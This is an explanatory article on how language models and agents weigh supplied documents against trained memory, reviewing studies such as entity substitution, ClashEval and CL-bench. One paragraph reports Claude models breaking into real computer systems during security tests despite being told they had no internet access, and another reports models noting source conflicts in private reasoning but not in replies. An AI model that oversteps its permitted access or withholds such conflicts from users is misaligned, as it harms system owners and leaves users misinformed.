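# When language model agents ignore the observations and documents in their context

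## What a model remembers and what it is shown

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its answer to a question depends on two sources. One is its training, which produces a fixed set of numbers, called weights, that encode much of what the training text contained. The other is the text supplied for the current task, such as the question, a document the user pasted in, or the output of a program the model just ran. The two often agree. When they disagree, or when the supplied text contains something that training never covered, models sometimes answer as if that text were absent, and at other times repeat it even though it is wrong. Researchers first studied this problem in systems that answer questions from documents. It now matters at least as much for agents, which are models that act through software tools and receive the results as text.

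Software gives the clearest example. SciPy, a widely used library of scientific functions for the programming language Python, used to offer a function called scipy.histogram, which sorts numbers into bins and counts them. The developers later removed it from the part of the library that programmers call directly and told users to call numpy.histogram, from the NumPy library, instead. If a model's training text ends before that release, it contains many programs that use the old name but no mention of the removal. When a programmer gives the model the new release notes and asks for a histogram, the model has to use the name in the notes instead of the one it learned, which no longer works. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the source of this example, examines how reliably a model follows the documents it is given when they conflict with what it remembers.

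Companies that build such tools are familiar with the problem. Schmid and McDonald (2026), in *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills*, write that Google DeepMind's models lack information even about themselves when they come out of training. Next.js, a framework for building websites, now ships with a notice telling coding agents that function names and file layout "may all differ from your training data" and that they should read the guide in the installed package before writing any code.

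### Parametric knowledge and context

A model's parametric knowledge, or memory for short, is what it can state from its trained weights (also called parameters) alone, with no document supplied. Methods exist for tracing an answer back to particular weights, but *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) describes them as expensive and prone to contradictory results when applied to only part of a model. In practice, researchers find out what a model knows by asking it.

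A model's memory is also firmer for some facts than for others. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, separates how often a fact appears in the training data from whether the training text gives a single consistent version of it. Training text probably names the director of a famous film both often and consistently. It may name the current prime minister just as often, but give several different answers. Frequency and consistency together shape the model's prior, which is the answer it would give before reading the new evidence and the probability it would put on that answer.

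Context is all the text that a model gets for the task at hand, including instructions, documents, tool outputs and the earlier turns of a conversation, some of which the model wrote itself. It is easy to change, since anyone can paste in another page. The model's memory is stored in its weights and is harder to change. Developers can edit the weights to alter a single fact or train the model further on newer text, but *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi et al., 2024), a survey of the field, lists drawbacks to both. An edit can leave the model inconsistent with itself, and further training is expensive and can erase older knowledge.

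The common alternative, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), leaves the weights unchanged. A search component searches a collection for passages relevant to the question, and the surrounding software places them in the context before the model answers. As Xu and colleagues point out, conflict then becomes unavoidable. The weights still hold the outdated fact, while the context contains the new one.

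### The agent loop

A basic RAG system searches once, before the answer. An agent can go on looking. It does so by means of tool calls: the model writes a line in an agreed format that names a program and its inputs, and the software around the model, the scaffold, runs that program. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, describe what the scaffold does as a loop. It formats the prompt, passes the tool call on, adds the result to the history, and repeats until some stopping condition holds. The text that comes back after an action is an observation, for instance a file listing, a search result or an error message. (Some papers call the scaffold a harness, a word that Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, keep for the layer that sets up the machine and marks the result.)

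Many agents follow a pattern from *ReAct* (2022), in which the model writes out a thought between one action and the next. A thought doesn't change the outside world or return an observation, so the model gets no new evidence until it acts, however long it deliberates. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a system for personal agents, argues that the pattern is valuable because an observation that contradicts the agent's expectation can inform the next thought and redirect the work without human intervention. This happens only if the model takes the observation into account when it writes that thought.

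Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, put the loop into symbols, for an agent that analyses a dataset $E$ in order to carry out a task $x$:

$$\tau = (u_1, o_1, \dots, u_n, o_n), \qquad o_i = \mathrm{Exec}(u_i, E), \qquad a = \pi_\theta(x, \tau)$$

Here $u_i$ is the action at step $i$, $o_i$ is the observation returned when that action runs on the data, $\tau$ is the record of actions and observations, and $a$ is the final answer. The agent is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights. $E$ does not appear in the last formula, so the data can reach the answer only through the observations, whereas $\theta$ is available even if the agent has looked at nothing.

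An agent can reach the right answer from memory or from the evidence it is shown, and neither the answer nor the full record of the run is enough to determine which it used. Zhang and Li prove this by constructing two agents that behave identically on the original data, down to the last tool call, although only one would change its answer if the data were different. An examiner who has only the original run sees the same record for both agents and must give them the same mark. To learn where an answer came from, one has to change the evidence and run the agent again. A model's context reliance is the extent to which its answers change when the supplied context changes.

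### Three kinds of knowledge conflict

The SciPy case is a knowledge conflict in the ordinary sense, because the context supports one answer and the model's parametric knowledge supports another. Xu and colleagues use the term more broadly and sort conflicts into three kinds, and later papers have largely kept this division.

Researchers have studied conflicts between context and memory more than any other kind. Xu and colleagues trace these conflicts to two causes. Either the world has changed since training, in which case the context is newer and right, or somebody has put false information in a web page or a conversation, in which case the context is wrong and memory may well be right. The model may not be able to distinguish the two cases, because in both the context contradicts what is stored in its weights.

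Documents can also contradict each other. A search for the histogram function may return last year's manual alongside this year's, or a fabricated article alongside an accurate one. Agents add more sources to the context, which creates more chances for disagreement. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) deals with agents whose stored notes contradict their "skills" (written procedures for particular jobs), when neither source has authority over the other.

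A model's memory can contradict itself, which shows when the model gives different answers to the same question worded differently. One cause is inconsistent training text. Xu and colleagues also name randomness in how a model picks its next word and the side effects of editing its weights. Augenstein distinguishes static facts, facts that change over time and facts that people dispute. Facts of the last two kinds are likely to have several answers in the training text.

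In practice, the kinds of conflict overlap. When two documents disagree, one often matches the model's memory, so the other contradicts both that document and the memory. For this reason, Jeripity Venkata treats disagreement between documents as one form of competition with memory.

### Five points at which evidence can fail

Conflict between what a model remembers and what it is shown explains only some of these failures. A useful file may have no effect on an agent even when the agent's weights contain no competing fact. It helps to trace a piece of evidence from the world to the answer and find where it was lost, which can happen at five points.

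1. The evidence never enters the context. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, give the example of an agent that refunds a duplicate charge, correctly as it happens, without first having checked that the charge was a duplicate.
2. It enters the context and gets no uptake, meaning no effect on the agent's later reasoning or action. One of the agents that Engländer and colleagues observed opened a help page listing a command that "returns the complete solution to this task", and carried on without calling it.
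3. The model weighs it and it loses to the prior. The measurements in a dataset point to one gene, prior knowledge of biology points to another, and the agent reports the gene it remembers.
4. The model judges it false or staged. In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3, running without its search tool, dismissed news articles and screenshots that showed the current date as fabrications, the news site Storyboard18 reported.
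5. It changes the reasoning but not the answer. An agent of Zhang and Li's had to name the gene that identifies endothelial cells, which line the blood vessels, in a dataset from which they had deleted that gene; it remarked that PECAM1 was missing and answered PECAM1 anyway.

What a model remembers and what it is shown are easier to separate in principle than in the record of a run. The record may contain many observations and still lack the one that mattered. Lin and colleagues insist that an observation is evidence only about the thing it describes. An agent that has looked up one charge and found $49.99 has not established the amount of another charge, even if the two amounts turn out to be equal.

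Uptake is even harder to judge. Ríos-García and colleagues use the term "evidence non-uptake" for cases where an agent gathers a result and proceeds without incorporating it. One can look for this in the agent's written steps, but a model might use a result without mentioning it, or mention it and act on something else. Lin and colleagues note that the record shows what information was available and what the agent did, but not what the model relied on internally.

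The same doubt applies to a model's statement that its surroundings are fake. In 2026 Anthropic examined incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, after reading in their instructions that they had no internet access. The company at first took the models' statements about being in a simulation as their actual beliefs. It later withdrew that reading and concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards an interpretation that let them continue the task. If so, the label "judged staged" describes what the models wrote better than it explains why the evidence didn't change their behavior.

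Trying to locate the failure is still worthwhile, because a fix for one kind may do nothing for another. Vercel, the company behind Next.js, put an index of documentation into a coding agent's file of standing instructions, so the agent no longer had to decide whether to fetch the documentation. That helps when evidence never reaches the context, but it would have done little for Gemini 3, which already had the articles in its context and treated them as part of a trick.

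### Two opposite errors

All five points concern good evidence that a model fails to use. A model can also make the opposite mistake and believe bad evidence, and agents are prone to this because tools can fail without reporting an error. *RSure-Agent* (2026), which studies agents that interpret remote-sensing images, distinguishes between whether a tool ran normally and whether its output was correct. A program that counts objects in a satellite image can run normally and still return the wrong number. An agent that uses this number, as agents generally should use tool results, may carry the mistake into its final answer.

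A model that always copied its context would never ignore a good manual, but it would also repeat every planted falsehood, so making models use their context more is not an aim in itself. Researchers count the two errors separately, as prior bias (keeping one's own wrong answer despite a correct document) and context bias (giving up one's own correct answer for a wrong document). Pushing a model towards its context should lower prior bias, but it is likely to raise context bias unless the model can also tell good documents from bad ones. Xu and colleagues make a similar criticism of the remedies in their survey. Some aim at faithfulness to the context and others at faithfulness to memory, regardless of whether the conflict arose from an outdated memory or a false document. Some of the researchers they cite would rather have the model report both answers and let the user choose.

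Whether a model should follow its context or its memory also depends on what the user asked for. Jeripity Venkata gives the example of a sentence that names the wrong director for an obscure film. A model told to answer from the document alone should give the wrong name, while one told to answer from its own knowledge should give the name it remembers. *Task Matters* (2025) likewise argues for methods that balance context and memory according to the task, and warns that blindly following the context could be especially harmful when one model evaluates another's output.

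Sometimes neither the model's memory nor its context is an adequate source for an answer. The agent whose dataset lacked PECAM1 could have abstained by replying that the available data did not answer the question. Its reply matched the answer key, so grading only for correctness would not have caught the problem.

Augenstein calls the question of when context should overwrite memory underexplored. For now, developers have to settle it case by case. Vercel, for example, tells coding agents to "Prefer retrieval-led reasoning over pre-training-led reasoning", but only for Next.js tasks. The rule is sensible there because the documentation comes from the people who write the framework and matches the version the programmer has installed. On the open web, the same rule would let whoever wrote the page that the search returned determine the answer.

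## Question answering with altered documents

Most experiments on knowledge conflict change the document to test whether an answer came from it or from the model's memory. The experimenter takes a question that the model can answer, edits the accompanying passage to support a different answer, and asks again. The first benchmarks built from such questions date from 2021 to 2023. Their results seemed to contradict each other, because some models kept giving the answers they had learned in training while others gave almost any answer the passage supported.

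### Swapping one name for another

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) automated the idea with a procedure called entity substitution. In one example, the question is whom the United States fought in the First World War, and the passage reports the declaration of war on Germany in April 1917. A program replaces every "Germany" in the passage with "Taiwan", but the model still answers "Germany".

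A test item is a triple $(q, a, c)$ of question, answer and passage, which the program turns into $(q, a', c')$, with a new answer and an edited passage. It handles answers that are people, dates, numbers, organisations or places. It usually draws the replacement from other answers of the same type in the dataset, so one year replaces another. The researchers judged 84% of the edited passages fluent, compared with 98% of the originals.

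They scored only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage. Each new answer then matches the original, matches the substitute, or matches neither. If $p_o$ is the share of original answers and $p_s$ the share of substitutes, the memorization ratio is

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

The ratio leaves out the many answers that match neither the original answer nor the substitute. For example, after a swap replaced the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" in a passage with "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird".

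Most of these tests used T5, a Google language model that the researchers trained further to answer questions from one retrieved passage. After training on Natural Questions, a collection of general-knowledge questions, it rarely gave the substitute answer in more than half of cases, and it returned the original in up to 20%. After training on NewsQA, which draws on news articles, it returned the original in up to 75%. The ratio rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion, both on questions from the training set and on new questions whose answers had occurred there.

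A T5 trained on poorly matched passages ignored the passage more often at test time. This was a reasonable thing to learn, since the training passages often lacked the answer, and it explains much of what the next study found.

### More passages, and better-written ones

Question-answering systems in practical use at the time read many passages at once, so Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, repeated the swap on Fusion-in-Decoder, which reads up to 100 passages. They changed the answer in every passage that contained it, and the system rarely gave the original answer. Chen and colleagues restate Longpre and colleagues' single-passage result as 17% original answers and 47% substitutes, a memorization ratio of 27%. With 100 passages, the ratio was 3.6% on Natural Questions. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, it fell from 34.8% with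 one passage to 8.5% with 100.

The low ratio seems to come from training with many passages, rather than from 100 passages outweighing the model's memory at test time. When Chen and colleagues trained the system on 100 passages per question but showed it only one at test time, the ratio was even lower, at 1.5%. A single retrieved passage contained the right answer for about half of the questions, while a set of 100 did so for nearly 90%. A system that usually finds the answer in its passages during training learns to look there.

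Memory also mattered when the passages disagreed. Chen and colleagues replaced the answer in a random half of the passages that contained it. On Natural Questions, the system gave the original answer 52% of the time and the substitute 25%. On TriviaQA, the figures were 59% and 15%. The researchers interpreted this as the system using memory to choose between the conflicting answers.

In another test, they changed the verb instead of the answer, so that a sentence about the Buffalo Bills' 1995 title said that the team "did not win" it. Even when they edited every sentence containing the answer, the system still gave that answer in 71% of cases after a negation and in 84% to 87% after three other kinds of edit. It seems to have picked a name or date of the right type without reading closely what the sentence said about it. A system that works this way would do well on entity substitution, so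 a good result there may not show that it follows the passage.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues suspected in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) that the swaps were too crude. If a program replaces Washington, D.C. with London in a passage about the American capital, the passage still mentions the Washington Monument, and a capable model may notice the inconsistency. So they had ChatGPT write passages from scratch.

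The researchers first asked each model questions without giving it any documents, and had it write an answer and supporting background for each. For example, a model asked to name the chief scientist of Google DeepMind might answer Demis Hassabis and describe how he founded the company. The researchers then picked a rival answer, such as Jeff Dean, and told ChatGPT to make up evidence for it. A separate program checked that each passage supported its answer. They also dropped questions on which a model changed its answer after reading its own background text, since its memory of those facts was evidently not firm.

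Xie and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. The models tended to keep their own answer when given a passage with a swapped name, as earlier work had found, but usually abandoned it when given a fluent false passage. On PopQA, a set of questions about subjects such as people, films and books, the models were given two false passages and none supporting their own answer. Their memorization ratios were then only 1.7% to 15.8%, with GPT-4 at 8.9%.

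Xie and colleagues then added a passage that supported the model's own answer. With one supporting passage and one false one, the share of cases in which models kept their own answer rose to between 43% and 65%, and GPT-4 did so most often. It kept its answer half the time even with two false passages and only one supporting passage. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the order of the passages may explain some of it. PaLM 2, a Google model, kept its own answer in 39% of cases when the supporting passage came first and in 72% when it came second. The order had little effect on GPT-4.

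### Reconciling the results

The models in these studies are now outdated, but the disagreement between the studies still affects how researchers interpret new results. Jeripity Venkata argues that the studies tested different situations and that this went unnoticed. When the model has only a single document to go on, whether it follows the document depends on how coherent the document is. When the model also has its own answer, the outcome depends on how strongly it favors that answer. Instructions that name the source to use override both factors.

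Jeripity Venkata put 450 PopQA questions to five recent models, each with a one-sentence false claim such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." In one condition, the claim preceded the question. In another, the model had already given its own answer in an earlier turn. Jeripity Venkata also tested 100 of the questions with an instruction to the model to use its own knowledge and a warning that the document might contain errors. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false claim.

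| Model | Claim alone | After the model's own answer | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 | 85 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 84 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98 | 96 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96 | 53 | 71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85 | 73 | 51 |

The instructions had a large effect in the experiment. When told to rely only on the document, all five models followed the claim every time.

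The evidence on firmness is good for four of the five models. After giving its own answer, Claude followed the false claim in 95% of cases when the question concerned an obscure subject and in 72% when it concerned a famous one, as measured by Wikipedia page views. Gemini's rate barely differed between the two. Answering first may not account for all of the extra resistance, because the message that introduced the false claim also began with "New source disagrees," a warning that was absent from the plain condition.

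Jeripity Venkata did not test coherence, the factor that is supposed to settle the original dispute. Every false claim was a bare sentence. The support for coherence comes from Xie and colleagues, who compared swapped and freshly written passages on the same models. The dispute was also smaller than Jeripity Venkata suggests. In the restated results from Longpre and colleagues, 47% of answers followed the altered passage, 17% were the remembered answer, and the rest were something else. Jeripity Venkata treats the 47% as the rate of ignoring the document and contrasts it with the 96% of answers that followed the document in Xie and colleagues' work. The explanation offered for Chen and colleagues' finding, that a large volume of evidence overwhelms memory, also does not fit the system that trained on 100 passages, read one, and still followed it.

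Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested coherence more broadly in *Memory vs. Context?*. They repeated a 2023 experiment by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick in which each prompt states a false capital for a country, such as London for Poland, and then asks for that country's capital in question-and-answer form. The original experiment covered small models from two families. The 2026 study covered 31 openly available models with up to 32 billion parameters and added five other kinds of fact, including who wrote a book and who founded a company. Replacing the bare false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) made all 31 models more likely to give the false answer. The median increase was 19 percentage points, with a range of 1 to 57.

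It isn't clear that coherence caused the effect, because the fluent passage is also longer, and length alone can change how often a model gives the false answer. On one 2.8-billion-parameter model from the Pythia family, inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93%. In other families, the same paragraph often lowered it. Stating the false sentence twice raised the share to between 85% and 97% on all the Pythia models.

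Larger models tended to keep the remembered answer more often, as Longpre and colleagues had seen with T5. The capitals of well-known countries were harder to override in 17 of the 31 models, but not in the largest one, Qwen3-32B. The results also depended on the wording of the prompt. Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital when asked in the question-and-answer form, but did so 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" (or the same phrase with the relevant country). A percentage from a single template is therefore weak evidence of how often a model keeps its remembered answers in general.

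It is uncertain how far these results apply to the assistants people use, because Fouilhé and colleagues fed all models raw text without the markers that normally separate a user's message from the reply, and read only the first ten tokens of output. This keeps the comparison between models even, but it leaves a model trained to reason no room to do so.

### Documents that are sometimes right

Longpre and colleagues wanted their models to follow the passage, even a false one, so that a system could keep up with changing facts. Other researchers want models to reject false passages. Under either goal, a model can get full marks trivially if every document in the test is wrong. It can copy every document if the test rewards following, or ignore every document if the test rewards resistance, although a model that ignores everything would be useless as a reader of documents.

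*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) avoids this by including questions on which the model is right and the document is wrong, as well as questions on which the reverse is true. It reports 1,294 questions in six domains, although its domain counts add up to 1,278.

| Domain | Questions | How the researchers altered the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Drug dosages | 249 | multiplied it by ten factors from 0.1 to 10 |
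| News | 238 | the same |
| Sports records | 191 | the same |
| Dates | 200 | moved the year by up to a century either way |
| Names | 200 | slight, significant or comical change |
| Locations | 200 | slight, significant or comical change |

The main novelty is that the documents are altered by degrees. The name "Bob Green" becomes "Rob Greene", then the invented "Bilgorn Grevalle", then "Blob Lawnface". Numbers allow finer steps. One question asks for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for treating agitation. The correct answer in the dataset is 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document and 30 mg with the true one. It also answered 45 mg when the document gave that dose, but went back to 20 mg when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg.

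The dataset has flaws. One of the paper's examples gives 49.45 seconds as the Olympic record for 10,000 metres of speed skating, which would require skating at over 700 kilometres an hour.

Write $r(q)$ for the model's answer to question $q$ without a document and $r(q \mid c)$ for its answer with document $c$. Wu and colleagues define three measures:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \Pr[\,r(q \mid c) \text{ is right} \;\mid\; c \text{ is right or } r(q) \text{ is right}\,]$$

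$$\text{Prior bias} = \Pr[\,r(q \mid c) \text{ is wrong} \;\mid\; c \text{ is right and } r(q) \text{ is wrong}\,]$$

$$\text{Context bias} = \Pr[\,r(q \mid c) \text{ is wrong} \;\mid\; c \text{ is wrong and } r(q) \text{ is right}\,]$$

As written, the last two formulas count every wrong answer, including those that match neither the model's earlier answer nor the document. The usual verbal definitions exclude these answers, as do the two bias columns in the results below, which are in percent.

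| Model | Model right, document wrong: keeps its answer | Adopts the document's (context bias) | Document right, model wrong: adopts the document's | Keeps its answer (prior bias) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5 | 31.3 | 90.1 | 4.2 | 74.3 |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6 | 40.1 | 88.1 | 5.1 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8 | 49.0 | 86.0 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 60.8 | 90.3 | 4.1 | 61.5 |
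| GPT-3.5 | 23.7 | 62.6 | 84.1 | 5.7 | 53.9 |
| Llama 3 | 20.8 | 52.9 | 79.3 | 4.1 | 50.0 |

(In another table, Wu and colleagues give bias rates exactly half as large, such as 30.4% for GPT-4o's context bias. Those look like shares of all the tested cases and not the conditional rates that the formulas define.)

Accuracy here is the average of the two columns of right answers, so a model that ignored every document or copied every document would score 50%. Llama 3 did no better than that. In 2024 these models rarely kept a wrong answer when given a correct document, at least on short factual questions with the answer plainly in the text. However, they often replaced a correct answer with a false one from the document. GPT-4o, then the highest-ranked chat model of the six, did this more than any other except GPT-3.5.

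In ClashEval, models adopted a document's value less often the further it was from their own answer. The decline was gradual, and its steepness differed by model and subject. For the same size of error, Claude Opus followed the document 30% less than GPT-4o. Longpre and colleagues had earlier seen a rough version of this pattern with T5. On questions close to its training data, T5 kept its original answer at least 83% of the time when a name was substituted for a date or number in the document.

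The model's confidence in its original answer had a similar effect. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability that the model assigned to each token of the answer it gave without a document. The higher this average, the less often the model switched to the document's value. The slope ranged from −0.1 to −0.45 depending on the subject. At −0.45, the model is 4.5 percentage points less likely to switch when the average probability is 10 points higher.

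GPT-4 followed documents less when told to use reasonable judgment than when told to adhere strictly to the text. Its confidence also had a larger effect on whether it followed them under the reasonable-judgment instruction.

#### A correction from token probabilities

If a model's confidence helps predict whether its own answer or the document's is correct, it can be used to choose between them. Wu and colleagues had the model answer once with the document and once without, then kept the answer with the higher average token probability. With this method, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 69.3%.

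The raw comparison is flawed because answers given with a document nearly always have high probabilities, presumably since the model only has to copy, while answers given from memory are spread almost evenly between low and high. The refined version therefore compares how high each answer's probability ranks among answers of the same kind, either from memory or with a document. This brought GPT-4o to 75.4%, GPT-3.5 from 53.9% to 70.1%, and Llama 3 from 50.0% to 64.9%.

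The correction reduces context bias but increases prior bias. When GPT-4o's own answer was right and the document was wrong, its rate of context bias fell from about 61% to 21%. When its own answer was wrong and the document was right, its rate of prior bias rose from about 4% to 17%. The correction thus prevents roughly 39 errors per hundred conflicts of the first kind and causes roughly 13 per hundred of the second. On these figures, it helps only if the document is wrong in more than about a quarter of conflicts. ClashEval deliberately contains far more false documents than a normal collection would, so a company searching its own well-kept manuals would probably get more wrong answers with the correction than without it. The correction also requires access to token probabilities, which not every provider offers.

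### The same questions for the models of 2026

If fame can stand in for confidence, Jeripity Venkata's results suggest that at least one of the regularities still holds in newer models. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on plausibility in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B. They built false documents around 86 exam-style questions in health, psychology and economics, and used only questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document. They also reused items from Xie and colleagues' collection and from FaithEval, a benchmark whose passages contradict common sense.

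Taken together, the five models chose the false document's answer on most multiple-choice questions, except on FaithEval. They easily rejected absurd claims but not expert-sounding ones. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 answered from their own knowledge most often. Three years after Xie and colleagues' experiment, models still usually accepted a well-written falsehood presented on its own, even when it contradicted their demonstrated knowledge.

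Luo and colleagues also checked whether the model tells the user about the conflict, which older benchmarks ignored. Only about a third of the answers did. Models that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep the right answer, though Gemini and Qwen sometimes pointed it out and then followed the document. Gemini and the two open models, Qwen and DeepSeek, noted the conflict considerably more often in their private reasoning than in the reply, so a user who saw only the reply would not have learned of it.

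In a second experiment, the models had to use the document in a task. One false text recommended draining the space around the lungs of a stabbed patient, whose symptoms called for draining the sac around the heart. The user might ask for help using it to expand personal study notes or to update an emergency department's protocol. Sonnet 5 was the most likely to refuse when the stakes were high. GPT-5.4 usually did the work and corrected the claim more often than the others. Plausibility had a large effect on all five models. Nearly every response flagged the least plausible documents, but only about a quarter flagged the most plausible. The same five models, rather than doctors or economists, rated plausibility, but the pattern agrees with ClashEval's. The pattern is unfortunate because users are least likely to catch subtle errors on their own.

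### Passages that nobody altered

All the results so far come from documents that researchers or their programs wrote or edited. Real search results may be long, vague, or only partly relevant, and they seldom state a single false fact outright. Chen and colleagues trained a program to detect conflicts between passages, using swapped names as examples. It was correct on 98.6% of test cases made the same way, but on only 14% when the conflict came from passages retrieved for another reading of an ambiguous question, and on 29% when it came from passages in versions of Wikipedia from two different years (a small test of 55 pairs). Chen and colleagues also found that the question-answering system favoured its original answer less when the rival answer was realistic.

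*A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) compares synthetic documents with retrieved ones. Its dataset, DRUID, pairs real claims with evidence retrieved to check them, and human annotators marked whether each text supports the claim. Compared with DRUID, two synthetic datasets, including Xie and colleagues', exaggerated features that are rare in retrieved text, and this inflated the measured use of context. Single document features, of the kind that laboratory studies vary one at a time, had little connection with how much models used real evidence. Properties related to the source mattered more. The near-total rate at which models followed the document in Jeripity Venkata's first column is therefore probably an upper limit for ordinary web pages.

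ClashEval also tested every question with the unaltered document. GPT-4o answered 47% of questions correctly without a document and 94% with it. On news stories, which were mostly too recent for its training, its accuracy rose from 9% to 97%. Its accuracy with the document was lowest on drug dosages, at 86%. However, these documents were about the easiest a model can get, because the questions were short and Wu and colleagues chose excerpts that stated the answers.

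Unaltered documents can also conflict with each other. Wikipedia passages can support incompatible answers, according to work cited in *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (2026). The WhoQA dataset, from *Who's Who* (2024), collects questions about people and things that share a name, so two articles can give different dates of birth and both be accurate.

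In *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), human annotators read the top ten Google results for each question and labelled the kind of disagreement they found. They had to do this by hand because a question that tends to produce conflicting answers does not always do so in a given set of results. Their categories distinguish pages that complement each other from pages that express conflicting opinions. Entity substitution measures only whether a model chose its memory or the document, and answers in these two categories cannot be graded that way.

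## Documents that contain new knowledge: CL-bench and agents' notes

In most experiments with altered documents, the model already had an answer of its own. Documents can also cover things that no model met in training, such as a company's internal procedures, so the model has no remembered answer that could conflict with the document. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at the Chinese company Tencent and Fudan University, tested how well models use such documents with CL-bench, a benchmark released in February 2026. The best of the ten models they tested solved less than a quarter of the tasks.

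### How CL-bench works

CL-bench has 500 contexts, 1,899 tasks and 31,607 grading criteria. Specialists wrote them, spending about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. They invented some of the material, including the laws and court precedents of a fictional country, and altered other material, such as historical events and the definitions of mathematical terms. The rest is real but obscure or very recent. The altered material can contradict what a model remembers, so CL-bench involves some knowledge conflict. Dou and colleagues report scores by subject and type of task, not by how the specialists made the material, so their results don't show how much this conflict lowers scores.

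One context is the software manual of a fictional drone company, SkyNet Logistics. The model must turn an operator's requests into code, using only functions from the manual. If a request is unsafe, it must refuse and offer a safe alternative. In one task, the operator wants drone D-998 to urgently deliver hazardous material to Sector 4 in gusting wind. The operator demands that the model skip the safety checks by calling `force_launch_override()`. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused because the manual lists no such function. But its alternative left out `Safety_request_airspace()`, which the manual requires for a legal flight, and did not fill in the drone's number or the destination.

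The answer met two of its four criteria and scored zero, because a task counts as solved only if the answer meets every criterion. Each criterion is a yes-or-no question about the answer, and GPT-5.1 grades the answer against them. Tasks have an average of 16.6 criteria.

The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model solved, then the percentage of its failed answers in which Dou and colleagues found each kind of error. An answer can contain several kinds of error, so the last three columns add up to more than 100%.

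| Model | Tasks solved | Context ignored | Context misused | Format error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7 | 55.3 | 61.5 | 35.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1 | 56.0 | 66.0 | 40.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1 | 59.3 | 65.4 | 33.9 |
| o3 | 17.8 | 59.7 | 65.1 | 33.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 17.6 | 58.8 | 65.8 | 36.0 |
| HY 2.0 | 17.2 | 60.3 | 65.6 | 35.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 3 Max | 14.1 | 65.1 | 64.3 | 39.6 |
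| Doubao 1.6 | 13.4 | 66.3 | 63.0 | 45.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2 | 66.1 | 60.0 | 38.4 |

The models solved an average of 17.2% of CL-bench tasks. When Dou and colleagues removed the contexts from a random sample of 1,000 tasks, GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9%. The models' successes therefore came almost entirely from the documents in those contexts.

The highest CL-bench score published since is 28.1%, which GPT-5.1 reached with extra steps around the model. All the models in the table date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Results for newer models are also hard to compare. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 solved only 3.7% of the tasks, with GPT-5.4 also serving as the grader. The paper attributes the low score to format errors and possibly a stricter grader, and draws no strong conclusions from it.

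### Ignored, misused or strictly graded

By Dou and colleagues' count, more than half of every model's failures involved ignoring the context. Models that solved more tasks tended to ignore it less, although Gemini 3 Pro had one of the lowest rates despite a below-average score. Strong and weak models misused the context at about the same rate. Dou and colleagues conclude that better models pay more attention to the context but still struggle to apply it correctly.

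The error analysis doesn't explain how answers were judged to have ignored the context, or whether people or a model judged them. This matters because ignoring the context is hard to separate from misapplying it. In the drone task, Gemini clearly did not ignore the whole manual, since it used the manual to reject the fake function, but it then left out a function that the manual made compulsory. That omission could be labelled as ignoring a requirement or as misapplying the manual.

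The low scores may also owe more to strict grading than to neglect of the document. Suppose a task has 17 criteria and the model meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of solving the task is then

$$0.95^{17} \approx 0.42$$

so it fails more often than not. As *ContextGuard* (2026) points out, a model can follow the main line of reasoning and still fail on a few scattered requirements. In one CL-bench task, GPT-5.2 worked out the correct angle at which an electron had entered a magnetic field, but failed because it didn't justify the assumed direction of the field or give the units of the position data.

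It is also unknown how well people would do. Dou and colleagues set no human baseline, because the experts who wrote the material could not be tested fairly and other people might lack the background to follow it. The grader, GPT-5.1, adds some uncertainty too. It agreed with two other grading models more than 90% of the time, and human annotators found its judgements accurate in more than 90% of 100 sampled answers. That is good agreement for most purposes, but an error rate of even a few percent is large relative to an average score of 17%.

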